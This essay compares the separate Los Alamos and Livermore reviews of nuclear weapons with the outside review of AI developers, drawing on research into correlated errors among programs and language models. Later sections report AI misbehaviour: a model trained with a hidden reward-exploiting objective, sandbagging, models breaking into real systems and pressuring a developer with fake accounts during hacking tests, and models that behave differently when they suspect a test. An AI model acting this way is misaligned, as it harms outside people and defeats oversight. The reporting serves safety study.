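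A less able critic can be more useful than a better one if its mistakes are unrelated to the first team's. If the first team missed 20 per cent of flaws and the second independently missed 30 per cent, only 6 per cent would get past both. This may be why the reviewer from Britain and the nuclear fuel specialist, neither of whom had worked on weapons systems, could help laboratories full of experts.

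### Twenty-seven versions of one program

From the late 1970s, some engineers hoped to make software very reliable by having several teams write the same program separately. A computer would run all the versions and take the majority's answer. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the wing flaps and slats on its A310, and Swedish railways used two for signals, turning the lights red if the programs disagreed. Predictions of very high reliability assumed that the versions would fail independently.

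In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs for a simple missile defence system that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same faults everywhere. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

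Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. The students had also given surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem they found hardest.

#### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist who had helped invent the method, and several of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson's experiment had measured casual classroom programming, with too little testing and no proper rules for keeping the programmers isolated. They believed a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before accepting the programs.

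Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments that had reported failure rates. They also pointed out that two programs can fail on the same input because of faults that look unrelated, so counting identical faults does not show whether programs fail independently. The UCLA group had not reported whether its programs did. A NASA team that included John Kelly, one of the critics, studied 20 programs developed by a method much like UCLA's and also found that the failures were not independent.

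Knight and Leveson seem to have won the argument about independence, but they neither claimed nor showed that extra versions were useless. Their programs failed 0.07% of the time on average, while groups of three that voted failed only 0.004% of the time. That is still more than twenty times the rate expected from three independent programs, so an engineer who assumed independence would have been badly overconfident. But it is a large improvement on using one program.

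Mark Joseph, one of the critics, argued that when most versions of a program fail but give different wrong answers, the system does not accept a wrong answer as correct. Knight and Leveson replied that a program which produces no usable answer has still failed. That is true on an aircraft in flight, which needs an answer immediately. Joseph's objection is more useful for the weapons laboratories, because Los Alamos and Livermore have months to resolve a disagreement. If they are wrong about a warhead in different ways, the disagreement gives them a reason to look again, so the dangerous case is when both reach the same wrong answer.

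Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming that failures are independent in systems that must almost never fail. Joint failures in such systems would be so rare that nobody could run enough tests to count them. Knight and Leveson could run a million tests, but the weapons laboratories have run no nuclear tests since 1992.

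### Can a backup make things worse?

The best-known case for duplication in government is a 1969 essay by the political scientist Martin Landau, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. Landau argued that an organisation with no overlap fails completely when one part fails. He was answering administrative reformers, who usually treated overlap between agencies as waste. Engineers build reliable machines out of unreliable parts by adding backups, and he thought American government did something similar with its two legislative chambers and its overlapping federal and state powers. A backup's benefit is harder for an auditor to see than its cost, because the backup helps only when something else breaks.

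Scott Sagan, another political scientist, was less hopeful. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he studied accidents and near-accidents involving American nuclear weapons and found that some safeguards had created new dangers. In January 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, in Greenland. Its crew had been watching the base there so that, if commanders lost contact with its warning radar, they could find out whether an attack had destroyed it. If the bomber had hit the radar and one of its bombs had exploded, this backup might have produced convincing but false evidence of an attack.

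Sagan argued in a 2004 article on guarding nuclear sites that a single cause can disable both a system and its backup. For example, the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986 after cold weather stiffened both the main rubber seal and its backup in a booster rocket joint. A backup can also add risks. An additional guard at a nuclear site might be a thief, much as an additional weapons laboratory employs more people who could leak secrets.

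People may also work less carefully when they know that someone else is checking. If this raised each team's miss rate from 20 to 30 per cent, and the correlation between their misses were 0.5, then 19.5 per cent of flaws would get past both teams. The country would be paying for two teams but catching almost no more flaws than one careful team would catch alone.

Finally, people may use the extra safety to take more risk. The night before *Challenger* flew, the company that made the boosters recommended launching, arguing in part that the second seal would work if the first failed.

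Landau and Sagan disagree mainly about how organisations behave, rather than about the arithmetic. Landau's argument depends on the parts failing independently, and Sagan thought that real institutions seldom keep them independent for long.

Shirking does not seem to be a serious problem at the weapons laboratories. The National Academies' committee thought that designers check their work more carefully when they expect expert reviewers, and each director has to sign for their own laboratory's warheads, so neither laboratory can easily leave the responsibility to the other. Greater risk-taking is more plausible. In 1995 the Energy Secretary described keeping three laboratories as a requirement for giving up nuclear tests, so the country gave up one check partly because it had another. That may well have been a good decision, but how good depends on how correlated the laboratories' mistakes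 are, which nobody knew then or knows now.

### What makes the two laboratories more alike?

Several things have probably made Los Alamos and Livermore more likely to make the same mistakes since 1992, though no public source quantifies the effect. Both laboratories hire from the same physics departments and must fit their models to the same old test results. Staff transfers and pressure to share codes also contribute. The National Academies advised the laboratory directors to watch who sits on review panels. A Livermore panel made up largely of former Los Alamos designers, for instance, would appear independent but might share most of its assumptions with the people it was reviewing.

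#### The loss of people who ran tests

A designer who worked before 1992 had probably seen a confident prediction fail in a nuclear test in Nevada. Designers at the two laboratories had worked on different devices and seen different surprises, so they had learned to distrust different things. Their successors learn mostly from simulations and from an archive that both laboratories use.

In 2015 the National Academies expected the share of scientists and engineers with hands-on experience of designing or testing nuclear weapons to reach zero "in the next decade or so". Someone who was 25 at the time of the last test is now about 59, so a few may still be at work. Retired designers also bring different experience to red teams and to a panel that reviews the deployed weapons each year for US Strategic Command, but eventually none of them will be available.

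The committee proposed a competition, perhaps every five years, to let new designers make mistakes on a real project. The laboratories would design, build and test a prototype. The tests would not involve a nuclear explosion, and the prototype would never enter the stockpile. The committee expected critics to say that this would encourage an arms race. The competition would give the two laboratories new and separate experience, but a non-nuclear test would not reveal the kind of failure that the W80 suffered in the cold.

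#### Shared contractors

The University of California ran both laboratories alone until companies took over in 2006 and 2007, after Congress ordered competitions for the contracts in 2004. According to the National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2012), the university, Bechtel, Babcock & Wilcox and URS were partners in both companies, and Battelle was also a partner at Livermore.

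This overlap, which people sometimes cite as a threat to independence, was not new, since the laboratories had shared a single manager for half a century. The National Research Council also found that the contracts contained very little about how to manage science. A company that handles payroll and construction at both sites is unlikely to give their physicists the same wrong idea about plutonium, though it might be more inclined to settle an embarrassing dispute quietly. The overlap is now smaller because Bechtel no longer helps to run Los Alamos, but the University of California is still a partner in both operating companies and Battelle still has a role at both sites.

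#### Forces in the other direction

The laboratories' separate codes and plutonium models help keep them from making the same mistakes. Their growing business with other customers also helps. In the 2013 budget year, research for other federal agencies made up 18 per cent of Livermore's budget and 9 per cent of Los Alamos's. The National Academies thought such research would provide more reviewers who understood the technology but did not work on warheads.

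The laboratories could roughly measure the correlation between their teams' mistakes by planting known errors in practice problems and giving the same problems to both teams. If each team missed 20 of 100 planted errors, both would miss about four of the same errors if their mistakes were independent, and about twelve if the correlation were 0.5. This estimate would be better than a guess, although planted errors may be easier to find than real ones and the designers might resent the exercise.

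### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Researchers can measure correlation much more easily in AI because they can give hundreds of models the same questions and count the shared mistakes. Most of this work is on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI systems that write software. They gave the original specification to 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. When these programs were run on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times if they had failed independently.

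Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake. They were supposed to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. Using different programming languages did not help much. Among pairs of programs that were written in different languages and had each failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs.

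Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131, mostly by outvoting a few bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed only 419 times. Those 419 failures came from mistakes that several programs shared, which voting could not correct.

#### Agreement on wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, using results from two public leaderboards. They also asked 20 models to rate how well the CV matched the job description in 1,800 pairs.

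| Data | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. But a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

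Some of this agreement may not reflect shared beliefs. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and if the official answer is wrong, every good model will appear to make the same error. Models can also favour a particular answer letter when they are guessing. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that, with overall skill set aside, this habit accounted for the largest shared pattern among 24 models, and that the pattern depended mainly on one very small model.

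In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for tempting wrong answers by estimating how often other models chose the same one on each question. Across 38 models and ten sets of questions, pairs of models still shared more wrong answers than chance would explain. The excess was about half as large among the pairs whose ordinary writing differed most in its patterns of characters. Differences in meaning alone had almost no effect, so two models can express different ideas and still make the same mistakes.

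#### Are more capable models more alike?

Most of the evidence suggests that more accurate AI models make more similar errors. Kim and colleagues found this pattern even after they allowed for company and architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. They compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone produces.

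Goel and colleagues also had models mark each other's answers. The markers gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even among models of equal accuracy. A marker that resembles the model it is marking therefore misses errors and is likely to mark them as correct.

These two studies used models that are now old. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies. The models judged which of two responses was better. The paper converted the correlation, r, into an effective number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the actual number of judges. The table gives the results on the same 400 pairs of responses.

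| Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Google Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Gemini, GPT, Claude and Grok models together | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

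Under the two-checker formula, two judges that each err 8 per cent of the time, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.56, will both err on about 4.8 per cent of cases, compared with 0.6 per cent if their errors were independent. The second judge would therefore catch only about 40 per cent of the first's mistakes, although it is right 92 per cent of the time overall.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) points the other way. On 62 tasks, the errors of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12, while those of the weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. A single pair of good models on 62 tasks is weak evidence against a trend across hundreds of models, but the result suggests that the trend may depend on the task.

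Nobody has established why better models make more similar mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult the small models found each question, the correlation among the large ones hardly changed. This suggests that the similarity doesn't arise merely because good models fail only on the hardest questions, which are hard for every model. They also gave small models extra training of a kind that developers use to improve answers, and the correlation fell slightly. Goel and colleagues found the trend stronger in models trained to follow instructions and doubted that a different architecture would be enough to remove it. Shared training data seems a likely cause, though neither study tested this directly.

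#### Estimates and forecasts

Models also make similar errors when they estimate numbers. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), different small models estimated unfamiliar quantities, and their errors had a correlation of 0.59. The correlation was 0.91 when one model answered repeatedly, so thirty of its answers were barely more informative than one.

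*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research, so the comparison is rough. Still, it is a reason not to assume that two AI models differ as much as two people would, and even two people with the same training can be too similar to make different mistakes.

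#### Does adding different models help?

Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of large commercial models and those of small open ones. Adding the five small models to the six large ones doubled the effective number of judges and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent, but GPT, Claude and Grok did better by themselves. A majority vote gives weak judges the same weight as strong ones. A weak judge that makes different mistakes would probably be more useful for raising objections that somebody then investigates, which is how the weapons laboratories use a reviewer.

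Adding more models also cannot help with a question that all of them get wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 per cent. A standard calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicts less than half that share. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. But the result suggests that even an accurate figure for r, measured on pairs, can understate how often a large group of checkers all miss the same thing.

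## What happens when AI developers are checked by outsiders and rivals?

AI developers have no equivalent of the yearly exchange between Los Alamos and Livermore. The nearest things are a 2025 exercise in which two companies tested each other's models, reviews by the nonprofit METR, government testing in Britain, and an experiment in which some of Anthropic's researchers searched for a flaw that their colleagues had planted. Most of these reviewers saw less than a weapons reviewer would, and nobody had to act on what they found. Unlike a warhead, an AI model may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently.

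| Check | Who the reviewers were | What they saw | Whose tools they used | Duty to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI–Anthropic exercise, 2025 | Rival developers of leading models | Public models, with some safeguards relaxed | Their own | None |
| Anthropic's auditing experiment, 2025 | Four teams of researchers | Three teams saw the model's internals and training data; one saw only its answers | Their own | None; it was a trial of methods |
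| METR's October 2026 review | Risk assessors who do not build leading models | Anthropic's internal risk report | None; they read and argued | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government testers who do not build leading models | Models, in some cases before release | Their own | None |

### Two companies test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, ran their internal safety tests on each other's publicly released models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public interface (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic tested four models that OpenAI was then using in ChatGPT. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models because they would have interfered with the tests. Public access does not include a model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produces) or its training data.

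OpenAI found that the Claude models were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. In a test of whether models make things up, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more and made up more. Anthropic found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). None of either company's models appeared to be seriously misaligned, which would mean pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

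Most of this seems to have been new to the public but not to the companies. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found "generally align with our own active research priorities", and that its own tests had already shown its reasoning models doing well. A company has some incentive to say that it already knew. But OpenAI did credit Anthropic with testing situations it had not concentrated on, such as whether a model would act as a whistleblower. The weapons laboratories hope that a second team will likewise examine what the first has not concentrated on.

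Using their own tools also caused the companies some problems. In one set of tests, OpenAI's staff gave Claude the same prompts they had found to work on particular OpenAI models. Claude did well, but an attack designed for one model may not work on another. In one jailbreak test, Claude looked weaker than o3 until OpenAI accounted for mistakes by the software that graded the answers. Livermore had a similar problem with the X-ray laser, when an instrument measured something other than the beam.

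OpenAI suggested more standardised testing software for future rounds. That would make the results easier to compare, but two companies running the same tests will also overlook the same things.

Rivalry did not make either company noticeably harsh. Each was reviewing products already on sale, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the results came out, so the exercise had little chance of stopping a dangerous release. It is unclear whether the companies have repeated it. A full counterpart to the weapons reviews would involve unreleased models and training data, which are what a commercial rival would most like to see.

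### Searching for a planted objective

Anthropic's auditing experiment, published in March 2025, gives some idea of how much the missing access matters. One group of researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective. Developers often use a second program, called a reward model, to score a model's answers during training. The researchers gave their model invented documents claiming that reward models had certain quirks, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit these quirks, and the researchers trained it not to admit doing so.

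Four other teams then looked for worrying behaviour and its cause, without knowing the objective or how their colleagues had trained the model. Three found the objective. They had the model's weights and training data, so they could search that data and use tools that identify concepts active inside the model. The fourth team failed; it could only send the model questions and read the answers.

Four teams are too few to prove that access made the difference, since the fourth might have been less skilled or less lucky. The experiment may also exaggerate the benefit of seeing the training data, because the researchers had written documents that described the quirks, and anyone who found them had most of the answer. A flaw that arises by accident might leave no such obvious evidence. Still, most outsiders have roughly the fourth team's level of access, as OpenAI did when it tested Claude.

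The organisers knew the right answer, so they could count the misses as well as the successes, an advantage that no weapons review has. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published a similar game that evaluated ten ways of detecting "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR does not build leading models, but it assesses them for several developers. Its reviews of Anthropic began with a trial in 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues argued that Anthropic's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read unredacted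 drafts, sent written questions and interviewed employees. In one case, METR's questions helped Anthropic notice that its staff had misunderstood each other about training methods that might make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor.

#### The October 2026 review

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supported the new rating with the claims that the company's models were unlikely to be very good at acting undetected, that training was unlikely to have given them severe hidden misalignment, and that safeguards would probably limit some of the harm if it had.

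In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less trust in Anthropic's training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

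The difference in reasons probably matters more than the agreement on the rating. If a model is safe because its developer trained it well, the next model may be safe for the same reason, but if it is safe only because it lacks some ability, the reassurance lasts only until a model acquires that ability. Anyone who saw only the two ratings would have missed this difference, much as the single pit lifetime NNSA published in 2006 concealed any disagreement between Los Alamos and Livermore.

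Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no tests of their own, much like a weapons red team that reads summaries. The review was still useful, because examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

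Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment. Its review probably adds less than a human outsider's would, because there is evidence that models tend to be lenient towards models like themselves.

#### More access, less to publish

METR got much more access for its next assessment, published in November 2026, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models in use in July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

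Readers cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to describe in general terms what was missing. Much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so letting other experts see it would have been especially useful.

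The weapons laboratories face the same trade-off, but Los Alamos can see Livermore's data because the government owns both laboratories and neither loses sales to the other. The people best able to judge an AI company's evidence on research speed work for its competitors, who would also gain the most from reading it.

#### Errors found before and during review

METR has also attacked developers' safeguards directly. In March 2026 one of its staff finished three weeks of trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses internally to monitor AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research reported on three weeks of similar work at OpenAI. According to METR, both attempts found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, which is a lot for one or two people in three weeks. Peer review at the weapons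 laboratories has produced few major corrections, but warhead design is a much older field, and its designers have had decades to fix the easier mistakes.

Preparing for a review exposed another error. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them with an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts. In August, before METR had analysed anything, staff gathering transcripts to share with it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). This fits the National Academies' suggestion that the main benefit of peer review may come during preparation for it.

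Outsiders also disputed what Anthropic told policymakers. The company wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", but later retreated from this claim. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which the campaigner Nathan Calvin listed the letter among the company's failings. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. Teller's claims about the X-ray laser lasted much longer than Anthropic's claim, partly because most of the evidence against them was secret.

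#### Does anyone have to answer METR?

Anthropic has often changed its reports after METR criticised them. METR (2026) reviewed a February report on Claude Opus 4.6, and by 3 March Anthropic had supplied a revised version, which METR also reviewed. In May METR (2026) found that another report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to amend the public text. However, a revised report does not necessarily mean that Anthropic changed the model or delayed its release.

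Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to decline to audit that client.

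The criticism about authority seems right. Amodei promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. But bank supervisors have legal authority, which METR's agreement does not give it. The criticism about independence is less persuasive when applied to what METR has published, since a reviewer that wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to call the company's report far from adequate. METR did, however, agree with the low rating, presumably the conclusion Anthropic cared about most.

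Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditors have no agreed way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. More authority would not solve this problem. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. The weapons laboratories can compare a predicted value with a known point of failure, but nobody can yet say where that point lies for misalignment, so an AI reviewer's conclusion depends much more on judgement. Cotra wants developers to publish more of the evidence so that other people can examine that judgement. Redactions like those in METR's November assessment are difficult to reconcile with this aim.

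Most of METR's detailed reviews concern one unusually cooperative company. In February and March 2026, METR also ran a trial assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all chose to take part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the assessment.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body founded in 2023. It says it had studied more than 30 advanced systems within about two years. It employs its own researchers and writes its own tests. It resembles JASON more than Livermore, since its staff are capable critics of systems they do not build.

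Developers seem to respond to AISI's work on safeguards. Its testers look for "universal jailbreaks", which get around a model's safety rules in general rather than for a single question. The time testers needed to find one rose about fortyfold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. The UK government reported this progress but conceded that the testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried. No company has to follow the institute's advice. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute is not seeking to impose requirements, though its work could later inform formal standards.

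#### The Mythos 5 incident

AISI's most striking finding came from a test that went wrong, a hacking exercise in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately turned on internet access, as was then their normal practice, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general products. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

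AI testers have a great advantage over warhead testers because they can run the same model many times. If a model misbehaves in about one run in five, a tester who tries it ten times has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing the problem at least once. Weapons designers usually had fewer chances to test a warhead type, and each test destroyed the device.

After AISI reported the incident on 4 August, Anthropic examined the same runs, and the two organisations published separate analyses on 23 October. This is perhaps the closest AI has come to the weapons laboratories' practice of having two teams study the same evidence. The tester had the raw data first, and the developer had to explain its own model's behaviour in public, though no law required it to.

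The incident also supports Scott Sagan's warning that a safeguard can create new dangers, because a safety test had consequences for people outside the exercise. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The four incidents that Anthropic disclosed separately had a similar origin, because an outside company had built the tests and a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

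In another AISI test, which a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert and, AISI says, did no damage.

### When the model notices the test

An AI model may recognise from the text of a test that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Warhead inspectors don't face this problem, because a corroded part looks the same whether or not they are there. Evaluation awareness matters mainly if it changes how the model behaves. The model may have learned in training that certain behaviour earns a good score, and may produce that behaviour only when it judges that it is being scored.

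AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering the possibility is weaker than believing it, and a model that suspects a test may still behave as it otherwise would. But suppose a model misbehaved in 10 per cent of real tasks and never when it suspected a test. If it suspected 96 per cent of tests, testers would see it misbehave in only 0.4 per cent of them. They would underestimate the rate of misbehaviour by a factor of 25, and running more tests of the same kind would not correct the error.

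A second tester would not necessarily help either. If OpenAI and AISI both wrote tests that a model could recognise, both would see its best behaviour and agree with each other.

Anthropic accepts that this is a weakness. Its August risk report lists limitations of its argument, including the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes. Evaluation awareness was also METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6.

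Anthropic and AISI both analysed the Mythos 5 incident, found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared, and saw newer models behave better. They disagreed about whether the newer models had improved because of better training or had noticed the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). When Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about plutonium, they could look for an experiment that would favour one model of the metal over the other. Another behavioural test may not settle the disagreement between Anthropic and AISI, because a well-trained model and one that had noticed the test could give the same answers.

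Wrongly believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so it may have attacked real systems partly because it thought they were not real. Test designers therefore cannot assume that a model will behave well when it suspects a test.

At present, testers learn whether a model suspects it is being tested largely from the reasoning it writes before acting. This source is becoming less reliable. AISI found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind those findings, that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening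 faster than they expected. If the 96 per cent figure fell for a later model, the model might have suspected fewer tests, or it might only have stopped writing its suspicions down. Someone with access to the model's weights could look for signs of suspicion in its internal activity, but for most models only the developer has that access.

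## Could a single AGI project create this rivalry internally?

OpenAI can test Anthropic's public models, but it cannot look through Anthropic's training data, because the two companies compete. A single AGI project would own all the leading models, so it could let a second team examine everything the first had done. But the leader who set up the second team could also merge it with the first or ignore its findings. Keeping two teams modelled on Los Alamos and Livermore separate for long enough to be useful would be much harder than setting them up.

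### Who wants a single project?

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Gibbons recounts in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026). The same year, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028.

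Supporters cite security and cost. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company, though it accepts that a national project would be hard to set up and secure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that the data centre for a leading model in 2030 could use as much power as a city of a million people and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. It proposes that the United States, its allies and the main AI companies share the cost, much as allied countries did for the F-35 fighter, which ran late and over budget.

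The philosopher William MacAskill wants a monopoly so that its owners can slow down. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he tentatively proposes a project with nine founding countries. The project's members would ban the training of leading models anywhere else. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to make most decisions alone, but major decisions would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

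In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer argues against central management or government ownership of AI.

American officials have shown interest without committing themselves. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. By June 2026, President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were both open to partial government ownership of AI companies, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Owning shares in several competitors would not turn them into one project. In October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). The "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced that month is a task force to coordinate federal policy, according to Fortune's *Trump names national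 intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have announced any plan to build AGI itself.

The government might not need to buy the companies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to the Defense Production Act, under which the President can make companies accept defence contracts and can control the supply of materials needed for them. If the government took most of the advanced chips for its own project, nobody else could train a leading model. Lawyers disagree about whether the President could do this without Congress or the courts.

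### One project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson, is the most useful comparison. It covers racing, security and the concentration of power, though they describe it as a rough research note.

The obvious argument for a single project is that without domestic competitors it would have less reason to cut corners, but Hadshar and Davidson doubt that the benefit would be large. Regulation could restrain several competing projects, and teams within one project might still race each other. Competition also gives companies reasons to be careful, since their rivals have an incentive to scrutinise their systems. If the West merged its projects, China might respond by merging its own and speeding up.

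The effect on security is also unclear. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. But it would attract more determined attacks, and it might grow to employ more people and occupy more buildings than the separate companies had.

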